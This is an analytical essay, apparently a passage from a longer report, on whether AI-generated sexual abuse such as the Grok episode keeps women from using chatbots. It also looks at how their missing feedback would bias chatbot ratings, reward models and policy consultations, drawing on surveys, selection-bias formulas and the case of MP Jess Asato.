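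About 80 per cent of ChatGPT users had typically masculine names in the months after its launch. By June 2025, 52 per cent had typically feminine names, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the feminine share kept rising in the first quarter of 2026. That quarter began in the middle of the Grok episode. If the episode had put large numbers of women off chatbots in general, the feminine share on ChatGPT, the most popular one, would probably have fallen.

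These data don't establish that women are now the majority of users. If 40 per cent of users had names the method can't classify, and 55 per cent of those users were men, women would be only about 49 per cent of all users even if they were 52 per cent of the classified ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI says more women than men now use ChatGPT* dates the change to a female majority to autumn 2025, although OpenAI's researchers had already put the share of users with feminine names at 52 per cent in June. When the true share is close to half, small changes in method can move the estimate above or below 50 per cent.

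The data could mislead in two other ways. OpenAI leaves out Codex, its coding tool, and thinks that technical work is probably moving there from ChatGPT. If most of the people moving are men, the feminine share of the remaining ChatGPT messages will rise even if women send no more than before. The data could also undercount women, because a woman who is nervous about being identified may sign up under initials or a man's name. OpenAI would then exclude her or count her as a man.

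Pew's survey supports the more cautious conclusion that men and women use ChatGPT about equally, since 44 per cent of each used it. Some commercial estimates show higher use among men. EMI Research Solutions, a market-research company, found ChatGPT use of 57 per cent among men and 44 per cent among women. Sensor Tower, which tracks mobile apps, estimated in 2025 that 68 per cent of ChatGPT's users were men. Pew's figures deserve more weight for the United States, because Pew designed its survey to represent all adults there and published its questions.

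### Grok and the other chatbots

Men and women use ChatGPT equally, but this isn't true of most of its competitors. The last column below is the ratio of the first two, or roughly the number of male users per female user.

| Chatbot | Men who use it | Women who use it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 13% | 15% | 0.9 |
| ChatGPT | 44% | 44% | 1.0 |
| Gemini | 29% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Copilot | 22% | 13% | 1.7 |
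| Character.ai | 4% | 2% | 2.0 |
| Claude | 9% | 4% | 2.3 |
| Grok | 11% | 4% | 2.8 |

Grok has the highest ratio of men to women, but Claude's is nearly as high, and the two could be equal given Pew's rounding. Grok's high ratio is consistent with its sexual images having driven women away, but men also seem to try more chatbots. Adding up each column and dividing by the share of each sex who use any chatbot gives about 2.6 products per male user and 2.2 per female user. Men who use ChatGPT are more likely than women who do to also use a second or third chatbot, which is often Grok.

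The gap on Grok also existed before January 2026. Sensor Tower estimated in 2025 that men made up 82.5 per cent of its users. Apptopia's *Anthropic’s Hopes of Claude Being a Mass Consumer Product May Be Over*, written after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in the autumn of 2025, gives Grok 337.4 per cent more men than women, or about 81 per cent men. The two companies disagree widely about ChatGPT, where Apptopia found almost equal numbers of men and women, so their agreement about Grok is somewhat reassuring. Pew's February figures imply that about 73 per cent of Grok's American users were men. The app companies' estimates and Pew's survey of US adults are too different to show that the gap narrowed, but they give no sign that it widened.

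A simpler explanation is that Grok is built into X. IBC reports figures from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, showing that men accounted for 63 per cent of the time UK adults spent on X in May 2024, or 1.7 hours for every hour spent by women. If American use of X is similarly divided, it would account for much of Grok's gap but not all of it. Meta AI is also built into social networks, including Facebook and Instagram, and slightly more women than men use it. The host network's audience seems to matter a good deal. Grok's reputation and its owner's politics may account for some of the remaining gap.

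Abuse could still have contributed. Women may use X less partly because of harassment there. If so, the explanation based on X use would itself include a chilling effect, though one that began well before Grok could generate undressed images of people. Some women may also have stopped using Grok in January. Identifying them would have required asking the same people about Grok in December and again in February, which neither Pew nor the app companies did.

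### Do worried women use AI less?

Stephany and Duszynski argue that women's concern about AI's effects on society helps explain why they use generative AI less than men. They analysed the 2023 and 2024 waves of a UK government survey, which had 9,172 respondents in total. Across both years, 20.9 per cent of men and 15.5 per cent of women used generative AI at least once a week for personal purposes.

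The study measured concern by recording whether each person saw AI as a risk to mental health, the climate, data privacy or jobs, and averaging the four answers into a score from 0 to 1. The score doesn't include abuse, and the paper's appendix covers several other risks, such as terrorism, bias and disinformation, but not harassment or sexual deepfakes. The study therefore can't show whether fear of abuse reduces women's use of AI. At most, it could make the idea more plausible by showing that other worries reduce their use.

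Here are the shares of women and men who used AI weekly in 2024, for everyone and for those who named each risk.

| Group | Women | Men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 14.7% | 20.4% | 5.7 |
| Mental health | 13.9% | 33.4% | 19.5 |
| Data privacy | 11.8% | 21.0% | 9.2 |
| Climate | 18.7% | 27.8% | 9.1 |
| Jobs | 11.9% | 18.7% | 6.9 |
| Disinformation | 12.4% | 16.0% | 3.6 |

Stephany and Duszynski emphasise that the gap between men's and women's AI use is widest among people worried about mental health. (The gap is given as 16.8 points in the paper's main text, rather than 19.5.) But women with this worry used AI almost as often as other women, and the gap is wide because men with this worry used it much more than other men, perhaps because heavy users had seen more of its effects. Women who worried about the climate used AI more than women in general. Only the figures for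 privacy, jobs and disinformation fit the idea that worried women use AI less, and in two of those three cases worried men also used it less.

Privacy is the exception, because women who named it as a worry used AI less than average, while men who named it did not. It is also the worry most similar to fear of a nudifier, since both concern what strangers might do with personal material. Disinformation, like deepfakes, involves convincing fakes, but the gap between the sexes was smaller among people who worried about disinformation than among everyone. Neither comparison can replace asking people about abuse.

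Stephany and Duszynski also tested how well concern predicts use. They built separate random forest models for women and men in three age groups, using digital skills, education, occupation and the concern score. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of questions about their characteristics. Among people aged 18 to 35, concern was the second most important predictor for women and the fifth for men. It ranked first for both sexes between 36 and 50. Among people over 50, it ranked first for women and second for men.

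Those ranks come from models with limited accuracy. Given one frequent user and one other person, the models would pick out the frequent user 61 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Concern accounted for only 9 to 20 per cent of the models' total predictive importance. Importance scores also don't show whether worried people used AI more or less. Men worried about mental health, for example, used it more.

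Stephany and Duszynski paired people from the 2023 survey with similar people from 2024 and counted the pairs in which the 2024 respondent used AI more. Among women up to 35, the 2024 respondent used AI more in 34 per cent of the pairs in which she was also more optimistic about AI's effect on society, and in 14 per cent of the other pairs. For men of that age, the shares were 38 and 22 per cent. The difference was statistically significant only for women, but at 20 and 16 points the two differences are too similar to show that optimism matters more to women. The comparison also involves different people in each year, and people who take up a useful tool may become optimistic because of it. Stephany and Duszynski accept that the comparison does not establish cause.

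### Reasons for staying away

Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) gives the main reasons people in the EU had not used generative AI. Of these non-users, 64 per cent said they did not need it, 14 per cent did not know how to use it, 9 per cent had not heard of it, and 7 per cent had privacy and security concerns. That leaves about 6 per cent for all other reasons. Even if fear of abuse accounted for both of these last two groups, it would be the main reason for only about one non-user in eight. Eurostat does not break these answers down by sex, so the share among women could be higher.

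Fear might still be a secondary reason for not using AI. DSIT (2026), the UK government's science and technology department, surveyed 30,698 UK adults between November 2025 and March 2026 and let non-users choose several reasons. Of the non-users, 44 per cent said they preferred to do things without AI, and 33 per cent cited privacy or security concerns. The options again did not separate fear of abuse from other fears, such as fear of a data leak.

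The same survey found that 88 per cent of adults were at least somewhat concerned about harmful AI-generated content and that 59 per cent had used generative AI in the previous three months, so at least 47 per cent must have been both concerned and recent users. The survey ran through the Grok episode, but it could not have detected women who stopped using generative AI because of it. Anyone who gave up chatbots in early January would still have counted as a recent user when the survey closed on 31 March.

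British women's reasons for using AI less in 2024 had more to do with unfamiliarity than with concern about its risks. According to Ofcom figures reported by Neowin, 29 per cent of women and 19 per cent of men did not know what generative AI was, and 30 and 23 per cent did not know how to use it. Fewer were concerned about its risks, at 17 per cent of women and 11 per cent of men. Unfamiliarity tends to fade as a product spreads, which would fit the rapid rise in American women's use after 2024, whereas fear of abuse would more likely have grown over those two years.

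Women's greater concern about online harm doesn't generally keep them offline. Ofcom (2024) found that British women and teenage girls worried more about such harm than men and boys did, yet women spent 33 more minutes a day online than men.

### Other countries and other targeted groups

A gap remains in the EU, where 35 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women had used generative AI in the three months before Eurostat's 2025 survey. *As AI use surges across the EU* (Trindade Pereira and Dumitru, 2026) reports that men were ahead in 21 of 25 countries and women in Estonia, Slovenia, Lithuania and Croatia. Estonia is also one of the countries where people use AI most. Women's lead there makes their lower use elsewhere in Europe look less like a fixed reaction to the technology.

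OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds even larger contrasts. People with feminine names send most of the messages in Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia. The share from people with masculine names is highest in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali, where women are generally less likely than men to be online. Unequal access to phones and the internet would produce that pattern without any abuse, although some families may restrict a woman's access because they fear for her reputation. OpenAI leaves out countries where it can't classify at least half of active users' names, so its ranking may omit some of the countries with the widest gaps.

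There is much less information on other groups that abusers target. Researchers can't tell from a name whether someone is gay, transgender or disabled, and names are a poor guide to religion and ethnicity. *Public attitudes to data and AI*, the government report on the 2024 wave that Stephany and Duszynski used, found that people from ethnic minorities were generally more optimistic than others about AI's effects on themselves and on society. We would not expect this if abuse had turned them against the technology, but the finding concerns attitudes rather than use, and it combines groups with very different experiences.

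### How large an effect could the totals hide?

Women's use rose while abuse spread, but it might have risen faster without the abuse. The American figures limit how much faster. In the United States, 50 per cent of men and 47 per cent of women use chatbots. If women would otherwise have matched men, then abuse and every other deterrent together reduced women's use by three percentage points. For abuse alone to have reduced it by ten points, 57 per cent of women would have had to use chatbots in its absence. This is possible, since women lead in some countries, but there is no particular reason to expect so large a lead in the United States. Comparing the sexes would miss any effect that reduced men's and women's use equally.

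A large general withdrawal of women from AI tools is therefore unlikely, but smaller or more specific effects would fit the same data. A woman might ask ChatGPT questions in private every day and never ask Grok anything under a post on X, where strangers can see her name and photograph. Pew's figure for Grok combines public requests with private use of the app, so it can't show whether women avoid only the public requests. The usage surveys also don't measure whether people press the rating buttons, report a model's faults under their own names or join public discussions about how a model behaves. Women could have stopped doing any of these things and still be counted as users.

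## Feedback data when a group is missing

A formula from survey statistics shows how far the ratings would shift if abuse drove some women away from rating chatbot answers. It implies that modest losses usually change the ratings little, unless the women who leave hold different opinions from those who stay.

### How large the error is

Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, gives the formula for surveys in which people decide for themselves whether to take part:

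bias ≈ Cov(ρ, Y) / ρ̄

Here ρ is a person's probability of taking part, ρ̄ is its average over the whole population, and Y is the person's opinion. For a choice between two chatbot answers, Y can be 1 for someone who prefers answer A and 0 for someone who prefers B. The covariance, Cov(ρ, Y), is negative when people who prefer A are less likely than others to take part, and zero when participation is unrelated to opinion. Because the formula divides by ρ̄, the same covariance causes a larger error when few people take part.

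In a hypothetical population of 100 women and 100 men who all rate answers, 60 of the women and 45 of the men prefer answer A, so A gets 52.5 per cent of the choices. If a tenth of the women then leave, and their opinions are typical of the women in the group, 54 women and 45 men among the remaining 190 people prefer A, and its share falls to 52.1 per cent.

The formula gives the same result. Women's participation is now 0.9, which is 0.05 below the new average of 0.95, and men's is 0.05 above it. Women's support for A is 7.5 points above the overall average, and men's is 7.5 points below it. The covariance is therefore −0.05 × 0.075, or −0.00375. Dividing by 0.95 gives a bias of about −0.4 percentage points.

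A loses its majority only if more than half the women leave. A product that attracts few women can shift the result more. If 73 per cent of the raters were men, roughly the share that Pew's survey implies for Grok's American users, A would get 49 per cent.

Training can enlarge these small differences. A developer who settles each disagreement by majority vote records A as the winner if it gets 52.5 per cent of choices and B as the winner if A gets 49 per cent, without recording how close the vote was. A reward model preserves that information better. When 52.5 per cent of choices go to A, training pushes the gap between the model's scores for A and B towards 0.10.

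When training the chatbot on those scores, the developer usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In theory, this training multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot originally wrote the two answers equally often, a β of 1 leads it to write A 52.5 per cent of the time, matching the raters. A β of 0.1, a common setting in research, raises that to 73 per cent. Losing a tenth of the women would lower the 73 per cent to 70, so a 0.4-point change in the ratings becomes a change of about three points in what the chatbot writes.

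### Targets and other women

So far, the assumption has been that the women who left had the same opinions as the women who stayed. Abuse makes that less likely, because it affects particular women and may change how they judge a chatbot's answers. A woman who has found a fake nude of herself may feel strongly about whether a chatbot should help edit a stranger's photograph.

Now suppose that 50 of the 100 women are targets of abuse. Of these, 80 per cent prefer A, compared with 40 per cent of the other 50, so 60 per cent of all the women still prefer A. The table shows what happens when different women leave. The last column gives the result after the developer reweights the data, counting each remaining woman's choice more heavily so that women and men have equal weight as groups.

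| Women who leave | Women who remain | Support for A | Support after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| A quarter of all women, at random | 75 | 51.4% | 52.5% |
| Half the targets | 75 | 48.6% | 49.2% |
| All the targets | 50 | 43.3% | 42.5% |

When 25 women leave at random, reweighting fully corrects the result. When all 25 are targets, reweighting recovers only 0.6 of the 3.9 points lost, and A no longer has a majority. With β at 0.1, the chatbot would write A 42 per cent of the time instead of 73 per cent. If every target leaves, reweighting makes the result slightly worse, because the women who remain like A even less than the men do.

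According to Bethlehem, weighting works only if participants and non-participants within each category hold the same opinions on average. To repair the data in this example, the developer would have to know which raters had been targets of abuse. It could then count each remaining target twice and recover the original 60 per cent among women. But raters would have to tell the company about the abuse, and some would not want to. The developer would also need a separate random survey to find out what share of all women are targets. Bethlehem shows that the precision of the corrected result would then depend largely on the size of that survey, however many people have rated answers. This correction is impossible if every target has left.

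The example is deliberately extreme. Suppose instead that one woman in ten is a target and that targets prefer A 20 points more often than other women do. Losing all of them would lower women's average support by two points and the balanced total by one. Their absence therefore seriously distorts the results only if targets are numerous or their opinions are very unusual. Their opinions may well be unusual on sexualised images and harassment, but there is little reason to expect this on recipes or tax returns. None of the rating studies described below recorded whether raters had been targets, so the real difference is unknown.

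### What women and men disagree about

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how much a model changes depending on which group's ratings it is trained on. They paid 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Participants rated the answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. The answers gave them plenty to disagree about because they came from a model without safety filters, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy or with a focus on equality.

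The paper reports that men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. This figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82, meaning that men's odds of choosing a higher toxicity category were 18 per cent lower than women's. If half of the women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45 per cent of the men would, a gap of five percentage points rather than 18. Men were also less likely to see stereotypes in the answers (odds ratio 0.79).

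Men and women did not reliably differ in their ratings of helpfulness, sensitivity or emotional awareness. The fourth link in the chain is that those who leave hold different views. The evidence here gives this some support for insults and stereotypes but none for helpfulness, which is much of what developers ask raters to judge.

Women also disagreed widely among themselves. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, so a rater's sex is a poor guide to how they will rate a particular answer. Because women disagree this much, their average rating can depend on which women take part. If they all agreed, losing half of them would not change the average.

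Ali and colleagues then trained two versions of each of seven small open models (1 to 14 billion parameters), one on women's toxicity ratings and the other on an equal number of men's. GPT-4o-mini, a separate AI model, scored the toxicity of the models' output. On a 100-point scale, the models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower than those trained on men's (3.5 in the paper's results section).

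This is direct evidence for the last link in the chain, since different raters produced different models. But the experiment compared ratings by women alone with ratings by men alone. If the effect grows in proportion to women's share of the raters, removing every woman from a balanced pool would make a model about 1.7 points more toxic, and removing a tenth of the women would add less than 0.1 points. The effect on a commercial chatbot would probably be smaller still, because most of its conversations have nothing to do with gender and its developer will also have trained it in other ways to avoid insults.

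How Ali and colleagues handled disagreement between raters made a larger difference. About three people rated each answer, and at least two of them disagreed in 85 per cent of cases. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity, in points on the same scale, compared with the untrained models.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 |
| Average rating for each answer | 22.9 |
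| Majority vote | 15.8 |
| One rater chosen at random | 14.6 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating beat majority voting by 8.4 points, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Some of that advantage may come from more training data, since keeping every rating gives about three examples for each answer instead of one. But that can't be the main reason, because averaging also leaves one example for each answer and worked nearly as well. Majority voting may have done badly because three people using a five-point scale often choose three different ratings, and the researchers broke these ties at random, which adds noise.

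The choice of training algorithm mattered even more. When Ali and colleagues trained models for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, one standard algorithm reduced toxicity by 15.9 points and another by 2.0. A developer's technical decisions can change a model much more than losing a modest number of women from the feedback data would. A developer can also reverse a bad technical decision without having to persuade women who left to return.

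Ratings differed more by ethnicity than by sex, though on different qualities. Black raters had 44 per cent higher odds than white raters of giving an answer a higher rating for emotional awareness, and 58 per cent higher odds for sensitivity. The two groups did not differ on toxicity. If abuse drove Black women away, their absence might affect a chatbot's emotional tone more than its rudeness. Only 18 raters used they/them pronouns, too few to show whether non-binary people rate differently.

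Models trained on white raters' judgments scored 4.6 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on Black raters' judgments. This doesn't show that they were better, because GPT-4o-mini did the scoring and its scores may reflect white raters' idea of emotional awareness more closely than Black raters'. Two human experts checked 50 of the scores and agreed with about 85 per cent, but two people can't represent every group's idea of emotional awareness.

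### Age and the choice between chatbots

When people compare whole conversations with chatbots, their preferences seem to differ most by age. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 chatbots. Each participant chose a topic, talked to two unnamed chatbots at once for at least three turns, then said which was better. The researchers recruited set numbers of people by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and weighted the results to match census figures.

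They measured how far a chatbot's rank within one group differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Because participants chose their own topics, some of the age difference may reflect what people talk about rather than what they like in an answer.

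HUMAINE's analysis has no category for gender, so it can't show how losing women would change the rankings. It does suggest that the age of those who leave matters. In Penney's survey, younger people and women were more likely to be chilled. If abuse drove away mainly young women, the ratings would shift towards the chatbots that older people prefer. Weighting by age could correct this if the young people who remained had the same preferences as those who left.

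HUMAINE also shows that some preference data reveals little about safety. Participants rated the chatbots as tied on trust, ethics and safety 65 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the overall choice. Most everyday conversations probably never raise a safety problem. To learn how women judge requests for sexualised images, a developer would have to ask about them directly, because even a balanced sample of ordinary chats would contain very few such requests.

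### Whose opinions reward models match

Researchers can also compare the preferences of finished reward models with those of different groups. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models, mostly in the third quarter of 2024. The study had each model score every possible answer to questions from American opinion surveys, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with how 60 groups of Americans had answered.

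The reward models differed greatly in how well they matched people overall. On a second data set, drawn from people's conversations with chatbots, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the order of groups, from best to worst matched, tended to be similar across the seven models. The average correlation between these rankings was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and much less similar for ethnic groups (0.3). The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

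The audit can't establish that Southerners rated most of the training data. Elle studied the models' scores, not who rated the training data, and at least one of the seven models drew on a data set that GPT-4 had rated. The ranking could also be consistent because a reward model that gives every answer a similar score will best match whichever groups are most evenly divided. To find out how a missing group affects a reward model, researchers would need to train the same model with and without that group's ratings, as Ali and colleagues did with much smaller samples.

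The audit is more useful for assessing one proposed remedy, in which a developer with too few women among its raters instructs the reward model to judge as a woman would. Elle tried three kinds of instruction across 180 groups, including a short description of a person and a direct request to answer as a member of the group. Most of the models matched the groups better without any instruction, though the effects were small. The instructions did not recover the missing opinions from these reward models, but newer models might respond better.

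### When departures cause more departures

A small initial loss could matter more if it made other women leave. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, modelled this with a simple equation for the number of users in a group:

N(t + 1) = N(t) × π(t) + β

Here N(t) is the number of users in round t, π(t) is the share of them who stay for the next round, and β is the number of newcomers in each round. (This β is not the penalty in the earlier formula.) If 100 women and 100 men join in every round and 90% of users stay, each group settles at 1,000 people, because the 100 who leave equal the 100 who join. If only 80% of the women stay, their number settles at 500, a third of all users.

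In the model, the share of a group that stays depends on how well the system serves that group. A developer who minimises the average error across all users gives more weight to the larger group. As women's share falls, the system makes more mistakes for them, and more of them leave. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, once a group's share begins to fall, it will keep falling. In their simulations, a group could become a small minority even when more people joined it than joined the other group in each round. They had no records of real departures and added simulated ones to a data set on incomes, so the work does not show that such a spiral has occurred.

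*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) calls this a sampling feedback loop and illustrates it with speech recognition. People with foreign accents may give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, which leaves the company with even fewer recordings of such accents to learn from. The company may not notice, because its new data come only from people who still use the product. If it measures accuracy among current users, accuracy will appear to improve when the people it served worst leave.

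Abuse by other users fits this model imperfectly, because a woman who gives up a chatbot after a stranger used it to make a fake nude image of her is not reacting to the quality of the answers she gets. Suppose the chatbot serves women and men equally well, so that 90 per cent of each would normally stay each round, but abuse drives out another 5 per cent of the remaining women. The share of women who stay each round is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. Their number settles at about 690, and their share of all users falls to 41 per cent and stays there.

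Zhang and colleagues' remedy would not help in this case. They show that if users leave because of errors, a developer can preserve each group's share by making the error rates equal. In the example, the error rates are already equal and women's share still falls to 41 per cent, so the developer would have to reduce the abuse.

A spiral could still develop if women's absence made the chatbot more willing to produce abuse. Ali and colleagues' results make this conceivable, since women rated the answers as more toxic than men did, and models trained on men's ratings were slightly more toxic. But whether an image tool will undress a real person depends heavily on its owner's rules. X tightened Grok's rules in January 2026 amid a public outcry, without waiting for new ratings.

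Users can also move to a competitor. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models several services that each improve for the users they have, while users move towards the services that make fewer errors for them. In the stable outcomes, each group ends up with a single service, and users are better served overall than when only one service exists. If a woman leaves Grok for ChatGPT, OpenAI gets her ratings instead of xAI. Grok's users are mostly male and ChatGPT's are balanced, which looks like this kind of sorting, though Grok's place inside X explains much of the difference.

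The model leaves out the harm that a service can do to a group that has left it. A woman who has left Grok can still be the target of a fake that someone else makes with it. If the remaining users want a tool that makes such fakes, competition might improve the answers women get from other chatbots while making Grok worse for women who never use it. Some women may also leave every chatbot, which Dean and colleagues can represent by adding a service that nobody runs and that never improves.

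### Paid raters and volunteers

Whether abuse reduces the supply of ratings depends on how the developer obtains them. Paid raters usually work in private, and a developer can set quotas. Petrova and her co-authors, who work for the recruitment company Prolific, paid participants £9 an hour. If a woman leaves such a panel, the company can recruit another, so the number of women need not fall. Her replacement may have different opinions, which brings back the problem of selection among women, but abuse gives few paid raters a reason to leave.

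Ali and colleagues' raters saw prompts that called women stupid and aggressive, and answers that described torture. A woman who has been through a campaign of abuse might reasonably turn down such a task. If so, the women most affected by abuse would be missing from the ratings that teach a model what is abusive, even though the quota for women was full. Nobody appears to have tested this. A cheap test would be to offer the same panel a neutral task and an unpleasant one, and ask those who accept each about their experience of abuse.

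Quotas also work only for the characteristics that a developer tracks and can recruit for. Ali and colleagues aimed for a balanced sample and got 549 women and 510 men, but only 46 of their 1,095 raters were over 60.

Volunteers are a much less balanced source. On websites such as Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two chatbots and vote for one. Petrova and colleagues criticise the site because its voters are anonymous and self-selected. Prolific sells the alternative, so it has an interest in this criticism, but the criticism is fair because a developer can't balance women and men without knowing which voters are women.

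Chatbots also let users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but few do. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe a commercial system in which only 34 per cent of rated answers had a thumbs-up. After correcting for selection bias, they estimated that 83 per cent of all answers were satisfactory. If both figures are right, users were about nine times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one.

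Losing a tenth of women is a small distortion by comparison. It makes a typical woman's rating 0.9 times as likely to reach the developer, while irritation makes a bad answer nine times as likely to get a rating. A developer who relies on these buttons has a serious selection problem even without abuse. The difference between the two effects is smaller when the developer wants to know which of two answers people prefer, since annoyance may increase the number of ratings for both.

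Morandi and Viswanathan also tested whether statistical methods can correct such data. They took a public data set in which GPT-4 had scored the answers, then simulated which answers users would rate. The simple average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 points from the true figure. A statistical model with rough information about how often users press each button was off by 4 to 13 points. Models without that information were off by 22 to 33 points, because few thumbs-up ratings can mean either that the answers are bad or that satisfied users don't rate them.

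Abuse would create the same ambiguity. If women's support for an answer falls after an incident like the Grok episode, women may have changed their minds, or those who liked the answer may have left. The developer couldn't tell which from ratings alone, and would need to follow the same users over time or ask some of those who had stopped rating for their views.

Collecting more ratings doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that half of users prefer answer A and half prefer B, and that 1.1 per cent of those who prefer A give a rating, compared with 0.9 per cent of those who prefer B. A will get 55 per cent of the ratings, whether there are a thousand of them or a million. The correlation between giving a rating and preferring A is about 0.01, yet a million such ratings are no more accurate than a random sample of about 100 people. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: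 "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves", as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) quotes him.

Organised groups can also take over an open vote. Bethlehem describes an online vote for a Dutch book prize in 2005 that drew more than 90,000 people. A new Bible translation that the organisers had not nominated won with 72 per cent because Bible societies and Christian media had campaigned for it. Women could gain influence through a similar campaign, for example if thousands of them agreed to mark down every sexualised picture that a chatbot produced. The people who make such pictures could organise in the same way, and they might have more time to do it.

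Developers can also learn from chat logs, the records of what users type and how they respond. Users don't have to press a feedback button to contribute, but daily users, who in the United States are more often men, contribute most. Abuse might also change what a woman types without making her leave. She might keep asking for help with her work but stop uploading photographs of herself, or avoid describing harassment to a company she doesn't trust. The developer would still have plenty of data from women, but little on the subjects where their views are most distinctive.

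The public text used in a model's first round of training, such as social media posts and encyclopedia articles, is the source most exposed to the kinds of withdrawal that surveys and records have found. Women who say they censor themselves on social media are withholding this kind of text, and toxic comments made Wikipedia's editors slightly less active. A developer can't set a quota for each group's share of this text, because much of it has no reliable record of who wrote it.

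The effect on a model would probably build up slowly, since the text it learns from covers many years. If women wrote 40 per cent of that text each year for 18 years, and abuse then cut their output by a tenth for two years, their share would fall to 37.5 per cent in those two years but by only a quarter of a point over all 20. The loss would be greater for recent subjects, which have no older text to learn from. AI abuse is one of those subjects, and a model might learn about it from text to which many targets of the abuse had chosen not to contribute.

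## Who is heard in decisions about AI

Many of the people who help make rules for AI have to do so under their own names and with their faces visible, so this is where fake sexual images are most likely to keep people out. Researchers have compared election candidacies with records of attacks. For other ways of taking part, published figures show who participated but not why others stayed away, so the link between abuse and missing input is inferred rather than measured.

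### Legislatures

Legislators vote on AI law and are the most visible participants in shaping it. Voters have to recognise them, so a woman in parliament can't protect herself by taking her photographs down. Women hold just under a third of the seats in the lower or only chambers of the EU's national parliaments, according to the totals used in Shultz's audit. Women were underrepresented long before generative AI, and the evidence is mixed on whether abuse makes this worse. In Germany, women's share of local candidates generally did not fall after attacks on politicians. In Italy, women mayors who had been attacked were less likely to stand again than men who had been attacked. Neither study looks separately at sexual fakes or at politicians who work on AI.

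A parliament can also lose input on AI even if all its members stay. Only some legislators follow the subject closely, and one of them might stop speaking about deepfakes after becoming a target.

### Jess Asato

Jess Asato, the Labour MP for Lowestoft in England, became a target shortly after speaking about AI. On 6 January 2026, during the Grok episode, she posted that using AI to strip women without consent was sexual assault. Around 11 January, users began prompting Grok for similar pictures of her, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). Her court filing also describes a video that was made from a television interview with her and depicts her being sexually assaulted.

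The timing suggests that users targeted her because of what she had said, though they may have noticed her only because the row had made her a more prominent politician. Either way, her public comments about rules for AI seem to have led to the abuse, and the video used material from a public appearance.

Asato did not withdraw. On 4 June she said she was suing xAI for invasion of privacy, according to AsiaOne's *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026). In July she asked the High Court to order the company to delete the images and stop Grok from making more. The case was still going on in late October, Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) reported. Asato has also kept her account on X. She said in PoliticsHome's *Labour MP Wants Tech-Facilitated Violence Against Women Defined In Law* (2026) that many politicians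 have left for their safety and well-being, but that she does not want to be "bullied off a platform".

Asato's case therefore has the first link in the chain but not the second. The abuse seems to have mobilised her. Hello Rayo's *Lowestoft MP says AI-generated images left her feeling "powerless"* reports that she said she will use the experience to try to strengthen the law. But she was speaking out before anyone made the images, so it is hard to know how much of her later campaigning the abuse caused.

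Few other targets have her advantages. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told the House of Commons that he was "100% behind" her. Dex Hunter-Torricke, a former communications adviser to Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, pointed out to PoliticsHome that most people lack the resources to defend themselves, especially in court. Fakes of members of Congress disappeared quickly, but the researchers who audited Congress wrote, in a passage quoted by The Markup, that women without those members' resources would be very unlikely to get such a quick response. Even a seat in parliament may not be enough, since X told Asato that the content she reported did not break its rules.

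Public cases are also a biased sample. Reporters hear about women who sue, campaign or give interviews. A ministry adviser who found a fake of herself and moved to another subject would probably never appear in the news. Well-known cases will therefore make targets look more defiant than they are.

### Open consultations

People can take part in most consultations without showing their faces, and often without giving their names. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined who answered three governments' calls for comment on AI. The table adds Canada's much larger consultation of October 2025, described in ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). (ISED is the Canadian government's innovation department.)

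| Consultation | Responses | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2023 | 510 | Individuals, 36% of the 447 published |
| United States, 2024 | 326 | Individuals, 74% |
| Colombia, 2024 | 73 | Academics, 58% |
| Canada, 2025 | Over 11,300 | Individuals, 83% |

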